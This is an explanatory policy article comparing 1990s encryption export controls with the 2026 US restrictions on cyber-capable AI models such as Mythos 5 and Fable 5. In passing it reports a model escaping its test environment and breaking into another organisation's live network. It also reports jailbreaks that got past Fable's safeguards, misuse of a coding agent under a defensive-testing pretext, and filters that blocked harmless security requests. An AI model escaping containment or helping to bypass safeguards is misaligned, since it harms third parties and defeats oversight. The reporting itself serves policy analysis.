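# Restricting cyber-capable AI models to one country and its allies: lessons from encryption export controls

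## Encryption export rules and cyber-capable AI models: the background

Export controls require a government licence before goods, software or technical know-how can go to a foreign country or a foreign person. From the Cold War until 2000, the United States used them to slow the spread of strong encryption abroad. In June 2026, it used export law for the first time against AI models already in service, when the Commerce Department told the US company Anthropic that it needed licences before any foreign person could use Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Both models are unusually good at finding and attacking flaws in software.

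Encryption export controls are the obvious precedent for restricting cyber-capable AI models, and officials, companies and courts left a long record of them. It is unclear how far that record can show whether a country could keep such models to itself and allied governments for long, or how much trying would harm its own companies and the defenders who don't have access to them.

### What encryption does, and who wanted it weak

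Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. An algorithm scrambles the data using the key, which in the 1990s was usually a string of 40 to 128 bits, according to *Encryption Export Controls*, a January 2001 Congressional Research Service briefing for US lawmakers. In a secret-key system, the sender and recipient share one key. In a public-key system, the recipient publishes one key and keeps a matching one private, so strangers can write to each other securely.

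Someone without the key can try every possible key, an attack known as brute force. Whether this is practical depends on key length, because each added bit doubles the number of keys. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a National Research Council study by an expert committee that advised the US government, reports that a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology recovered a 40-bit key in eight days in January 1996, using a single $83,000 graphics computer. The machine tested about 830,000 keys a second and would have needed 15 days to try them all. At the same speed, trying every 56-bit key would have taken about 2,700 years.

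The National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign communications for the US government, had good reason to prefer the shorter keys. Decoded Japanese messages let the US Navy concentrate its forces before the Battle of Midway in 1942, and in the 1990s the agency estimated that its intercepts had benefited US industry by tens of billions of dollars over several years. Strong encryption can make a message unreadable, and even weak encryption, if enough people use it, prevents an eavesdropper from skimming traffic to find what is worth reading. The committee's study, published by the National Academies, considers a case where one message in 1,000 is interesting. If intercepting a message costs X and decrypting it costs Y, each interesting message costs 1,000X + Y when only the interesting ones need decrypting, and 1,000(X + Y) when all of them do. With X at $1 and Y at $10, the cost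 rises from $1,010 to $11,000.

So the agencies gained from keeping encryption rare as well as from keeping it weak. Senior intelligence officials accepted that they would become less able to read foreign traffic in the long run, and the National Research Council committee concluded that the controls served to delay the spread of strong encryption. The committee said the controls also served to give officials a view of the market and some influence over it, because companies had to show the government any product they wanted to export.

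In 1997, NSA's deputy director, William Crowell, told a House committee that lifting controls at once would "ultimately result in the loss of intelligence" (quoted in Best 1998, *The Encryption Debate*). Crowell conceded that foreign companies sold encryption and that anyone could download it, but he expected serious customers to still want American products that came with support. The White House (1996) also gave a law-enforcement reason for the controls, the use of encryption by international criminal organisations.

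### How a licence worked

The State Department controlled exports of arms through the Munitions List, and the Commerce Department controlled exports of civilian goods with military uses through the Commerce Control List. Encryption was initially on the Munitions List. In the early 1990s, a company that wanted to sell strong encryption abroad applied to the State Department for a licence, and NSA advised on how sensitive the product and the buyer were. A licence normally covered a particular recipient and stated uses. The exporter had to write the conditions, such as a ban on passing the product on, into the sales contract. If the buyer broke them, the US government could prosecute, refuse further exports or ask the buyer's government for help. The National Research Council committee called these remedies "cumbersome, uncertain, and slow".

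Which list a product was on mattered greatly to its seller. The State Department had no deadline for licensing decisions, could refuse on the general ground of the national interest, and could ignore the fact that a foreign firm sold the same product. Courts could not review its decisions. Commerce had 120 days, needed specific grounds for refusal, and had to consider foreign availability, meaning whether a comparable product existed abroad. Its decisions could be challenged in court. It also usually reviewed a product once, while the State Department reviewed each sale. Companies therefore spent much of their effort on getting products moved from the State Department's list to Commerce's.

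Disclosing encryption software or technical data to a foreign person counted as an export even inside the United States, so a researcher who discussed advanced cryptography at an American conference with foreigners present risked heavy penalties. Such a disclosure is called a deemed export, and the concept matters again because the 2026 order covered foreign nationals living in the United States.

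The government loosened the controls in steps. Until 1983 every encryption export needed its own State Department licence, but from that year some licences covered several customers. In 1992 the government agreed with the Software Publishers Association, a trade body, to let mass-market software with 40-bit keys move to Commerce Department control. Encryption of this strength became known as export-grade. President Clinton ordered the transfer of all other commercial encryption in November 1996, and it took effect on 6 December, according to the Commerce Department's *2003 Foreign Policy Report* (2003). But the Congressional Research Service reported that Commerce did not have to consider whether similar encryption was available abroad, the Justice Department gained a vote, and makers of 56-bit products had to promise to add key recovery, a design that lets a third party obtain the key, within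 two years. The administration dropped that requirement in 1998, and in January 2000 it let companies export encryption of any key length to most customers after a technical review.

### What a cyber-capable model does

A cyber-capable AI model can find software flaws and write working attacks on them with little human help. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* points out that these are separate skills. Finding a flaw means noticing that a program mishandles some input, while writing an attack, or exploit, means working out the exact input that crashes the program or makes it run the attacker's commands. An attacker needs both skills, and until 2026 AI models were much better at finding flaws.

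Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company's researchers put a program and its source code on an isolated machine, asked the model to find a security hole, and left it to work on its own. The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, ran the program to test the guess, and wrote a report with a demonstration attack. Many copies worked in parallel on different files, and a final copy checked whether each reported flaw was real and worth attention.

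One find was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known mainly for its security. When OpenBSD sends data to another computer, it keeps a list of the stretches that the other computer has not yet confirmed receiving. Its code checked where a newly confirmed stretch ended but not where it began. An attacker could send a starting number about two billion out of range, which made the arithmetic overflow and let the number pass two tests that no genuine value could pass together. The system then deleted the only entry in the list, tried to write to the place where it had been, and crashed. Anyone able to connect to an OpenBSD machine could crash it this way. The thousand runs that produced this and several dozen other findings cost less than $20,000.

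The bigger change was in exploits. Given flaws already found in the Firefox browser, Anthropic's previous model, Opus 4.6, produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, also reports a jump. The institute tested models on a simulated company network where a full takeover requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in three of ten attempts, and later versions are stronger. The network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the test doesn't show how the model would do against a well-protected target.

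The same ability serves attackers and defenders because their work is the same until near the end. The report on the OpenBSD flaw gave the developers what they needed to fix it, and it would have been just as useful to an attacker. Carlini and colleagues did not train the model to hack. General gains in coding and reasoning made it better at both hacking and patching. Even a patch can help an attacker. Mythos Preview wrote working attacks unaided from the public identifier of a known flaw and the code change that repaired it. Once a fix is published, users now have to install it before attackers use it to write an exploit. In one later test, Mythos needed 31 minutes to write an exploit for a disclosed flaw in Windows, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

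A model cannot easily tell who is using it. In September 2025 Anthropic detected what it judged to be a Chinese state-sponsored group using its coding agent against about thirty organisations. The group claimed to be doing defensive testing and had the model do 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, according to *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), a study of what US controls mean for other countries.

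Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to benefit more than attackers eventually, as they did with fuzzers, tools that bombard a program with random input to make it crash. But they think attackers could have the advantage first. This is the argument for restricting access at first. Like the NSA's argument, it is about delay, so that important systems are patched before everyone has the tool. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a more ordinary danger. The attackers in the campaigns they reviewed got in through unpatched systems, default credentials and exposed services, which organisations can fix without a frontier model.

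### Hosted, open-weight and vetted

A trained model consists of a very large set of numbers called weights. Anyone who has the weights and enough computers can run the model. Companies supply models in different ways, which vary in who holds the weights.

The provider of a hosted model keeps the weights on its own or rented computers, and users send requests over the internet. The provider can add safeguards, such as refusal training, filters and monitoring, and can close accounts. Anyone may download an open-weight model, and its maker cannot recall it or see how people use it. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters (individual weights). Woodward and Rogoyski report that British and American government testers found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. On a 32-step network exercise like the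 one Mythos Preview was the first to finish in April, Kimi K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded in six or seven.

Some hosted models go only to vetted users, and Mythos is the main example. Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview to a small group of companies and open-source developers through Project Glasswing, so that they could repair widely used software. In early June it added about 150 organisations, bringing the total to about 200, according to Insurance Journal (2026). The new members came from more than fifteen countries. On 9 June it released Mythos 5 to this group and Fable 5 to the general public. They are the same model, but Fable has stricter safeguards, which at launch sent risky requests on cybersecurity and biology to a different model. Days later the US order took both offline. Anthropic then restored Mythos 5 for some US organisations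 with the government's approval. It released Mythos 5.1 by the start of September, again only to vetted partners, as reported in Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), and Mythos 5.2 in November. OpenAI has a similar arrangement for its cyber models.

Vetting can also apply to a model's output. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a scheme that, since August 2026, has let business customers scan their code with Mythos 5 without prompting it themselves. They receive a list of flaws and suggested patches but cannot ask for an exploit.

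### Where the two goods differ

Encryption protects its users, so a foreign company that could not buy a strong product was easier to spy on. For the NSA, that was the purpose of the export rules. Cyber-capable AI models can be used both to attack software and to repair it, so withholding one hinders defenders as well as attackers. Some of those defenders may maintain software that American hospitals and banks use, so a refusal can also harm the United States. That risk had no close parallel when the NSA wanted foreign messages to stay readable.

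Encryption software was also harder to control after export than an AI model that runs on its developer's servers. Encryption programs are small, and RC4, one of the two algorithms in the 1992 agreement, fits on a page. Once a copy was abroad, the government could rely only on contracts and courts, and the National Research Council committee guessed that hundreds of thousands of people had the skill to download such software from the internet. A user of Mythos never holds a copy. Every use is a new request that Anthropic can refuse, and by default the company keeps 30 days of data for safety monitoring, according to its product page, *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Encryption officials had no comparable power to withdraw a product after delivery. This power has a drawback, because allies are aware of it too. In June, businesses and government users in friendly countries lost access to the models without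 warning. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that if such models become important to defending critical infrastructure, dependence on foreign-controlled ones is a serious national security exposure. They call that exposure prospective for now, because basic security failings still account for most successful intrusions, but they expect it to grow as the models improve.

Hosting protects only the hosted model, though. If someone steals its weights, or a rival publishes weights that can do the same work, the situation is much closer to that of encryption code in the 1990s. Kimi K3 would fill 2.8 terabytes at one byte per parameter, which is easy enough to copy, but running it takes far more computing power than an encryption program ever did, which may keep some attackers out for a while.

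The pace is also different. The 40-bit limit of 1992 was still the general limit four years later. Anthropic went from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5.2 in seven months, and the score on CVE Rediscovery, a benchmark built on publicly catalogued flaws, rose from 78.3 to 89.6 per cent between the last two versions. A rule based on the most capable model in April would have described an outdated product by November.

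## Defining what is restricted: key length and measured hacking ability

An export restriction needs a criterion that companies can apply to their own products and officials can check. Key length was a convenient criterion for encryption, but hacking ability has no equivalent, and every criterion officials have tried for it has a serious defect.

### Key length as a legal line

The 40-bit rule for mass-market software covered only two algorithms, RC2 and RC4. Officials judged other designs case by case, and they approved the 56-bit Data Encryption Standard (DES), the government's own published cipher, for certain uses such as financial transactions. *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security* (Blaze, Diffie and colleagues, 1996) explained that if a cipher has no shortcut, the only attack is brute force, and the number of possible keys determines how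 much work that takes. A vendor knew the key length from its own design, and an official could confirm it without a laboratory.

Key length also determines how long a given computer needs to try every key. A computer that tests one million keys a second needs about 12.7 days to try all 2^40 values of a 40-bit key, and on average it finds the right one in half that time. A 56-bit key has 2^16, or 65,536, times as many possible values, so the same computer would need about 2,280 years to try them all. Two such computers would take half as long, because each can search half the keys independently. Anyone who knew an attacker's budget could therefore estimate which keys that attacker could break.

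Key length measures strength only if the cipher is sound, and Blaze and colleagues noted that cryptographers consider this "a rash assumption". Attackers could use shortcuts against every known public-key system, so these systems needed keys at least ten times longer for the same protection. Even among sound secret-key ciphers, a slow set-up procedure could add the equivalent of up to eight bits of key length. These differences are one reason to name the permitted algorithms alongside the length, as the 40-bit rule did.

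### How the line decayed

In July 1995 Hal Finney, a contributor to the cypherpunks mailing list for privacy-minded programmers, published a recorded Netscape session encrypted with an exportable 40-bit key and challenged readers to break it. Damien Doligez, a French researcher, found the key in eight days, using about 120 workstations and a few parallel computers at three French institutions. Another group succeeded at almost the same time. *SSL message broken* (That Whispering Wolf, 1995), a post to a security mailing list, reproduces Doligez's announcement, including the decrypted order form of a fictitious customer. Doligez wrote that exportable encryption was supposed to be weak enough for governments to break and strong enough to resist amateurs, and that it failed to resist amateurs.

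In January 1997, RSA Data Security, which sold encryption and wanted the rules loosened, began offering prizes for breaking keys. Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, won the 40-bit contest three and a half hours after it opened. *Last nail for US crypto export policy* (Goldberg 1997), which announced the result, quotes the decrypted message: "This is why you should use a longer key." Most of the speeds and shares of keys in the table come from Clayton's *Brute force attacks on cryptographic keys*. The last column is the number of possible keys divided by the average speed.

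| Date | Key | Computers | Time taken | Share of keys tried | Time to try every key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 1995 | 40-bit | About 120 workstations and a few parallel computers | 8 days | Just over half | 15 days |
| August 1995 | 40-bit | Machines of about 200 volunteers | 32 hours | 47% | 2.8 days |
| January 1997 | 40-bit | About 250 idle university machines | 3.5 hours | About a third | 11 hours |
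| February 1997 | 48-bit | Several thousand | 13 days | 58% | 23 days |
| Spring 1997 | 56-bit DES | Up to 14,000 in a day | About 90 days | 52% | 174 days |
| Early 1998 | 56-bit DES | Tens of thousands | 39 days | 88% | 44 days |
| July 1998 | 56-bit DES | One PC with about 1,500 custom chips | 56 hours | 25% | 9.4 days |
| January 1999 | 56-bit DES | The same machine and nearly 100,000 PCs | 22 hours | 22% | 4.2 days |

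The finishing times depended partly on luck. The last two winners found their key after searching about a quarter of the possibilities, while the winners in early 1998 searched almost nine-tenths. The time needed for a full search is a fairer measure, and for DES it fell from 174 days to 4.2 in under two years. Faster chips alone would have cut it by little more than half. The rest of the drop came from volunteers and one purpose-built machine.

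The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American civil-liberties group, built that machine to show that officials were overstating the strength of DES. EFF's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) About the Electronic Frontier Foundation's "DES Cracker" Machine* (1998) puts the budget at $210,000, including $80,000 for design. Fewer than ten people worked on it, all part-time. In June 1997, in front of a House committee, the FBI's director had asked NSA's deputy director how long a $3 million Cray supercomputer would take to break one message. "64 bits, 7,000 years," he replied. Early in 1998 a Justice Department official told senators that breaking one 56-bit message had taken 14,000 ordinary computers four months, and that the FBI had no such resources. Both officials based their figures on general-purpose computers, which are much worse at testing keys than chips built only for that task.

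Officials could have raised the limit, but they had limited room to do so. They wanted a length that NSA could break and other attackers could not, and even a much larger budget lets an attacker break keys only a few bits longer. Blaze and colleagues estimated that an intelligence agency with $300 million of custom chips could find a DES key in 12 seconds, and a company with $10 million in six minutes. That thirtyfold difference in speed equals slightly less than five bits of key length. They also assumed that computing power per dollar doubles every 18 months, which adds one bit to the length an attacker can break. At that rate, if only the agency could break a key in a given time, the company could do the same about seven years later. The estimates overstated attackers' speed, since EFF's machine needed 4.5 days on average where they had predicted three hours for $300,000. Correcting for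 this changes the date when a key becomes breakable but doesn't widen the gap between the agency and the company.

The contests embarrassed officials and may also have contributed to the relaxation of export controls in 2000. Trei, who helped RSA design the contests, later said they played an important part, though he was not a neutral judge.

### Intrusion software: a definition by function

Hacking tools had no measure comparable to key length, so governments defined them by what they do. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a non-binding agreement under which some forty states coordinate their export controls, and in 2013 its members added "intrusion software" to their list. *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again* (Ruohonen and Kimppa, 2019) examines the definition clause by clause. The definition covered software specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as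 antivirus products, or to defeat protective countermeasures, such as sandboxes, which confine a program so that it cannot reach the rest of the computer. The software also had to extract or change data, or to divert a program from its normal path so that it ran instructions from outside. The members controlled the systems for commanding and delivering intrusion software and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself.

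This wording caught defenders because they need the same things as attackers. A researcher who wants to know whether a flaw is serious writes an attack that exploits it, and the attack has to get past the same protections a criminal would face. Ruohonen and Kimppa argue that the wording could reach vulnerability scanners, fuzzers and even firewalls. That seems too strong for firewalls, which aren't designed to avoid detection. But the version the Commerce Department proposed in May 2015 expressly included proprietary research on vulnerabilities and penetration-testing products, which companies use to find holes in their own networks by attacking them. Google complained that the rules were dangerously broad and vague, and that licences would burden companies that pay outsiders to find flaws in their products.

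Commerce received almost 300 comments and gave up the proposal. US negotiators went back to Wassenaar in 2016 and 2017, according to *Information Security Controls* (2021), the rule in which Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security finally adopted the control. Ruohonen and Kimppa report that the negotiators wanted to remove the concept of intrusion software altogether. They failed and the definition stayed, but in December 2017 the members narrowed the control to "command and control" tools, excluded products that only deliver basic updates, and exempted technology exchanged to disclose a vulnerability or respond to an attack. Whether a given exploit falls under the definition or the exemption still depends on the circumstances.

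The 2021 rule then relied mostly on who receives the item. It created License Exception ACE (Authorized Cybersecurity Exports), which lets a company ship controlled cybersecurity items to most countries without a licence. The exception does not cover the most heavily sanctioned countries, and it generally excludes government users in a longer list of countries of concern and private users in a shorter list that includes China. A private recipient in a country on the shorter list can still qualify if it belongs to a favoured category or needs the item to respond to an attack. An exporter cannot use the exception for any destination if it has reason to know that someone will use the item on a computer system without the owner's permission. A company could therefore ship a tool to a French bank without a licence, but would generally need one to ship it to a Chinese ministry.

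The bureau expected little disruption. Under the classifications it revised, companies made 980 shipments worth $39.1 million in 2020, and only 120 of them, worth $1.9 million, went to countries where the exception would generally not apply. Those classifications also covered other goods, so the figures are only a rough guide to the hacking-tool trade. However, DLA Piper's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2021), a law firm's note to clients, calls the exception "highly fact-specific" and useful only for a narrow set of transactions. Both views could be right, because most shipments may go ahead without a licence even though the exporter still has to establish each time who the customer is, what kind of user it counts as, and what it intends to do.

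In the eight years from 2013 to 2021, the drafters never found wording that separated attack tools from defence tools by what they do. Instead, they made a broad definition tolerable by adding conditions about the recipient and the purpose. A restriction on AI models will probably need similar conditions, since the models are also useful for both attack and defence, but it will have to be written much faster.

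### Training computation

In January 2025 the Commerce Department set the first American threshold for restricting AI models, which was based on training computation and did not mention hacking. King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* (2025) describes the new classification, 4E091, as covering the weights of closed models (those whose developers have not published the weights) trained on more than 10^26 computing operations. The licence requirement applied worldwide, with exceptions for companies from close allies.

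Developers can calculate a model's training compute from their own records by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the time they ran. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second would reach 10^26 operations in about 116 days. As with key length, a company can work this out before the model is finished. An official who doubts the figure needs the training logs or evidence of how many chips the company had.

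The figure measures training effort. Key length had a known relation to the computation needed to break a message, but nobody has a formula that predicts a model's ability to write an exploit from the number of training operations. A developer could stay below the threshold and compensate with better data, with training on a stronger model's answers, or by giving the model more computing time when it works on a problem. The drafters did close some routes by covering models that someone had altered by further training, and foreign-made weights if the developer used advanced chips subject to US rules. They left out open-weight models, so a developer could escape the control by publishing the weights for anyone in the world to download.

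They also left out any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight one. This made sense, because there is little point in licensing a model when a better one is free to download. The threshold would also rise automatically as open models improved. But someone would have had to judge which of two models was more powerful, and counting operations was attractive because it avoided that judgment.

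No one learned how the threshold would have worked in practice, because the Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025, the month most companies had to start complying. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the administration's position as a policy of non-enforcement. A fixed threshold would have had two problems. As computing gets cheaper, more ordinary models cross it, and as training methods improve, models below it become dangerous. The second problem looks more serious for hacking. Johnson's *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking* (2026) reports that cheaper mid-tier models had improved dramatically at it by August 2026.

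### Scores on hacking tests

A hacking test at least measures the ability that worries officials. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, instructs agencies to develop a classified process for assessing the hacking ability of AI models. The director of the NSA sets the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". This designation is not an export control. Developers take part voluntarily and can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and the section that sets this up does not authorise mandatory licensing. The "covered frontier model" is still the closest the United States has come to a legal category that depends on a hacking score.

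The government finished the framework by its August deadline but did not publish it. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the covered models, the thresholds and the list of trusted partners all remained unknown to much of the industry. According to The Next Web, developers learn the threshold only "as appropriate". Secrecy has a use, because a developer who knows the test tasks can train a model to pass or fail them. But it also means that an AI company has to ask the government whether its model is covered, whereas a software company in 1996 could check its own product against the 40-bit limit in a minute.

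Even a published threshold would leave a model's classification uncertain, because its score depends on the test conditions, including the tools the model has. Mythos Preview would have found much less without the source code, the test machine and the copies that checked its findings, all of which Anthropic provided. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) argues that testing a model alone materially understates the risk, and that evaluators should assess the whole system, including the harness, the software that runs the model and passes results back to it. Booz Allen is a consultancy that wants the government to invest in AI attack and defence, but Anthropic's own method supports this point. Someone could therefore raise a model above a legal threshold after its classification by writing a better harness, without changing the weights.

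The budget for attempts matters as much. Suppose a model completes a simulated network attack in one attempt out of ten, as Kimi K3 did on an exercise of this kind, and each attempt is independent. The chance of at least one success in 30 attempts is 1 − 0.9^30, or about 96 per cent. A model that succeeds three times in ten reaches 97 per cent after only ten attempts. An attacker who can keep trying therefore gets nearly the same result from both models, but pays for about three times as many attempts with the weaker one. If officials set the limit at a 20 per cent success rate, they would restrict one model and leave the other unrestricted. If they asked instead whether a model can finish the exercise within a generous budget, they would restrict both. Real attackers cannot always try again, since a failed attempt may alert the target, so a test without active defenders understates the risk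 of repeated attempts to the attacker.

Safeguards make hacking ability harder to measure. A model that refuses to write exploits will score close to zero on a test of writing them, however capable it is. To measure its ability, testers have to switch off the refusals and filters or get around them. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are the same model with different safeguards. With the safeguards off, they should get the same score, and a rule based on that score would restrict a product that the general public was using safely. With the safeguards on, Fable would score much lower, but only until someone found a jailbreak. According to Mayer Brown's account of the press reports, the June 2026 action began when a US company told senior officials that researchers had found a way past the safeguards. A drafter has to choose which score counts and say who repeats the test when a new jailbreak appears. The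 testing can also be hazardous. Booz Allen describes an incident in July 2026 in which a model escaped its test environment and broke into another organisation's live network.

Test scores go out of date quickly. Booz Allen had to append results for newly released models to its report, and these replaced some of the original rankings. Once most models can finish an exercise, it no longer separates the dangerous ones from the rest, and officials need a harder one. If officials keep the old threshold instead, it covers more products each month, including some that anyone can download.

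### Naming the model

In its letter of 12 June 2026 to Anthropic, the Commerce Department restricted the company's Mythos and Fable models by name, without using any measurement. A second letter, on 26 June, lifted the requirement for "the Claude Mythos 5 Model" where the recipient was one of the organisations listed in an annex, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The 2025 rule had covered weights, a file that someone can copy. Mayer Brown notes that the 12 June letter treated access to a hosted model as an export, which Commerce had not done before. A control on weights alone would have left foreign customers free to send requests to Anthropic's servers.

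Restricting models by name is the easiest rule to apply, since nobody has to test anything or count operations. It is also easy to get around. A company can release a successor under another name, unless the drafters extend the restriction to later versions and derived models, which requires a test of what counts as derived. A foreign customer who loses one model can move to a competitor's that is just as good. A list of names is also out of date as soon as a new product comes out. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 within five months of the first letter, and OpenAI announced GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November. *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance* (Johnson, 2026) describes it as a model for finding and patching vulnerabilities. Commerce can add a name by sending another letter, which takes far less time than amending a definition at Wassenaar.

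The burden falls on companies that have not received a letter, because a list of names gives them no rule to apply. Six days after the first letter, Rep. Liccardo's office pointed out in its *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) that an action against a single model raised important questions for the wider American AI industry. Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could identify the technical parameters that concern it and publish them under 0Y521, a temporary classification for items without a permanent entry on the Commerce Control List. That would give developers a common understanding of the threshold, but it would also bring back the problems of measuring one.

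Officials could combine the two approaches by keeping the test secret but publishing the names of the models that cross the threshold. Exporters and their customers would then know which existing products need a licence. A developer would still not know whether its next model needs one until the government had tested it, so testing would have to be fast enough not to delay every release.

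## Choosing the legal order and carrying it out: the June 2026 case

A definition has no legal force until officials put it into a binding order. The type of order determines how much warning companies get, which agencies review the decision and whether outsiders can read it. In June 2026 the Commerce Department sent its order as a private letter to one company, Anthropic. Within five hours, Anthropic's two newest models were offline for everyone, including Americans. The department withdrew the restriction 18 days later.

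### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to its vetted partners on 9 June. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said Anthropic had told the government about the Fable release several times and nobody objected. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that Anthropic says it had explicit approval. Administration sources remember more conditions, and say in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) that they told Anthropic the launch would be the first test of the 2 June executive order on reviewing new models.

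On Thursday 11 June, Amazon told officials that its researchers had found a way past Fable's safeguards. Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and at least five other companies contacted officials that evening and the next morning. One official said the administration then spent hours early on Friday trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. An Anthropic source said that in a 1 p.m. call the company was told to take both models down within 90 minutes because of a "national security threat", and was given no details. A source told Fortune (2026) that the company had not heard of such a threat before.

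The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., less than a day after Amazon's warning. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the company needed a licence before it could provide either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, adds that the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties and applied until further notice.

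The restriction covered Anthropic's own foreign employees as well as its customers. Since the company could not tell which users were foreign, it switched both models off for everyone, and by about 10 p.m. Fable was unavailable. Older models such as Opus 4.8 stayed available. Although the order targeted foreigners, Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* lists the National Security Agency, which had been using the latest version of Mythos, among the affected users.

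### What the jailbreak showed

David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, gave the fullest public version of the government's case the next day. He said a trusted partner of both sides had demonstrated a jailbreak that made a "cyber weapon" operable, and that Amodei had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Officials told Fox Business that the workaround opened the full hacking abilities of Mythos, which would have made the public product equivalent to the restricted one. The letter's legal justification was the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) reported that one official wanted the models locked down until the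 government had hardened its own systems, perhaps within a few weeks. Anthropic had made the same argument for delay when it restricted Mythos in April.

Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that evening, that it had received only verbal evidence. As the company understood it, the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. Anthropic said the model had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to fix anything.

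Anthropic's later account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), acknowledges that in one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic gave the same task to eight other models, including its small Haiku 4.5, two OpenAI models and Kimi K2.7 from China's Moonshot AI, and all eight produced the same demonstration. The company said it had set Fable's filters to block many harmless security requests as a safety margin, and that Amazon's researchers had got past the filters only for requests within this margin, not for dangerous ones. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the researchers had asked what any defender would ask.

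These tests are good evidence about the flaws in Amazon's report, but weaker evidence about what else the technique could have extracted, which was what worried officials. Testing that would have required trying the technique on much harder targets and comparing the results with those of Mythos. But officials gave no examples when they told reporters that the jailbreak unlocked everything, and there is some evidence against their claim. Anthropic says that the Commerce Department's own testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, examined the safeguards from before and after the episode and found both extraordinarily strong.

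The two sides also applied different standards. Officials treated a working bypass as a reason to stop the product, while Anthropic asked whether the bypass gave an attacker anything not already available elsewhere. The first standard is quick to apply, but nearly every model would fail it, since by Anthropic's own admission no developer can currently prevent all jailbreaks. The second requires running the same test on competing models, which is hard to do in less than a day, from Thursday evening to Friday afternoon.

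### Partial permission and withdrawal

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day for the next two weeks. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for organisations on an attached list and for their foreign employees. The list named more than 100 American companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Anthropic's own foreign staff also regained access to the model. They had been barred from it for two weeks, while officials wanted the company to repair its safeguards. Fable stayed restricted. Axios, which saw the letter, reported that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time and noted Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases".

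On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, citing a new evaluation of the risk that the models would reach the wrong users. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to recognise Amazon's technique. The company says the classifier blocks the technique more than 99 per cent of the time and passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8. It also blocks harmless coding and debugging requests more often than before. Anthropic promised designated agencies early access to its most capable new models and their safeguards, prompt notice of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. It also agreed to work towards a voluntary industry-wide standard.

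Fable returned worldwide on 1 July. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) noted that it was unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials. Anthropic wrote on 30 June that it was still coordinating with the government to extend Mythos to the rest of its partners at home and abroad, although Lutnick had just announced that nobody needed a licence for it.

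### The law behind the letter

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is the main statute under which the Commerce Department controls civilian goods, software and technology with military uses. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies the act through the Export Administration Regulations. Lutnick's letter relied on two powers. The first, in the act, lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. The second, in the regulations, lets BIS inform a company that a specific export needs a licence because of an unacceptable risk that the item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries.

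Lawyers call this kind of notice an "is-informed" letter. It binds the company immediately, and BIS does not have to publish it or invite comments. Just Security, a law and policy journal, notes that Commerce had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

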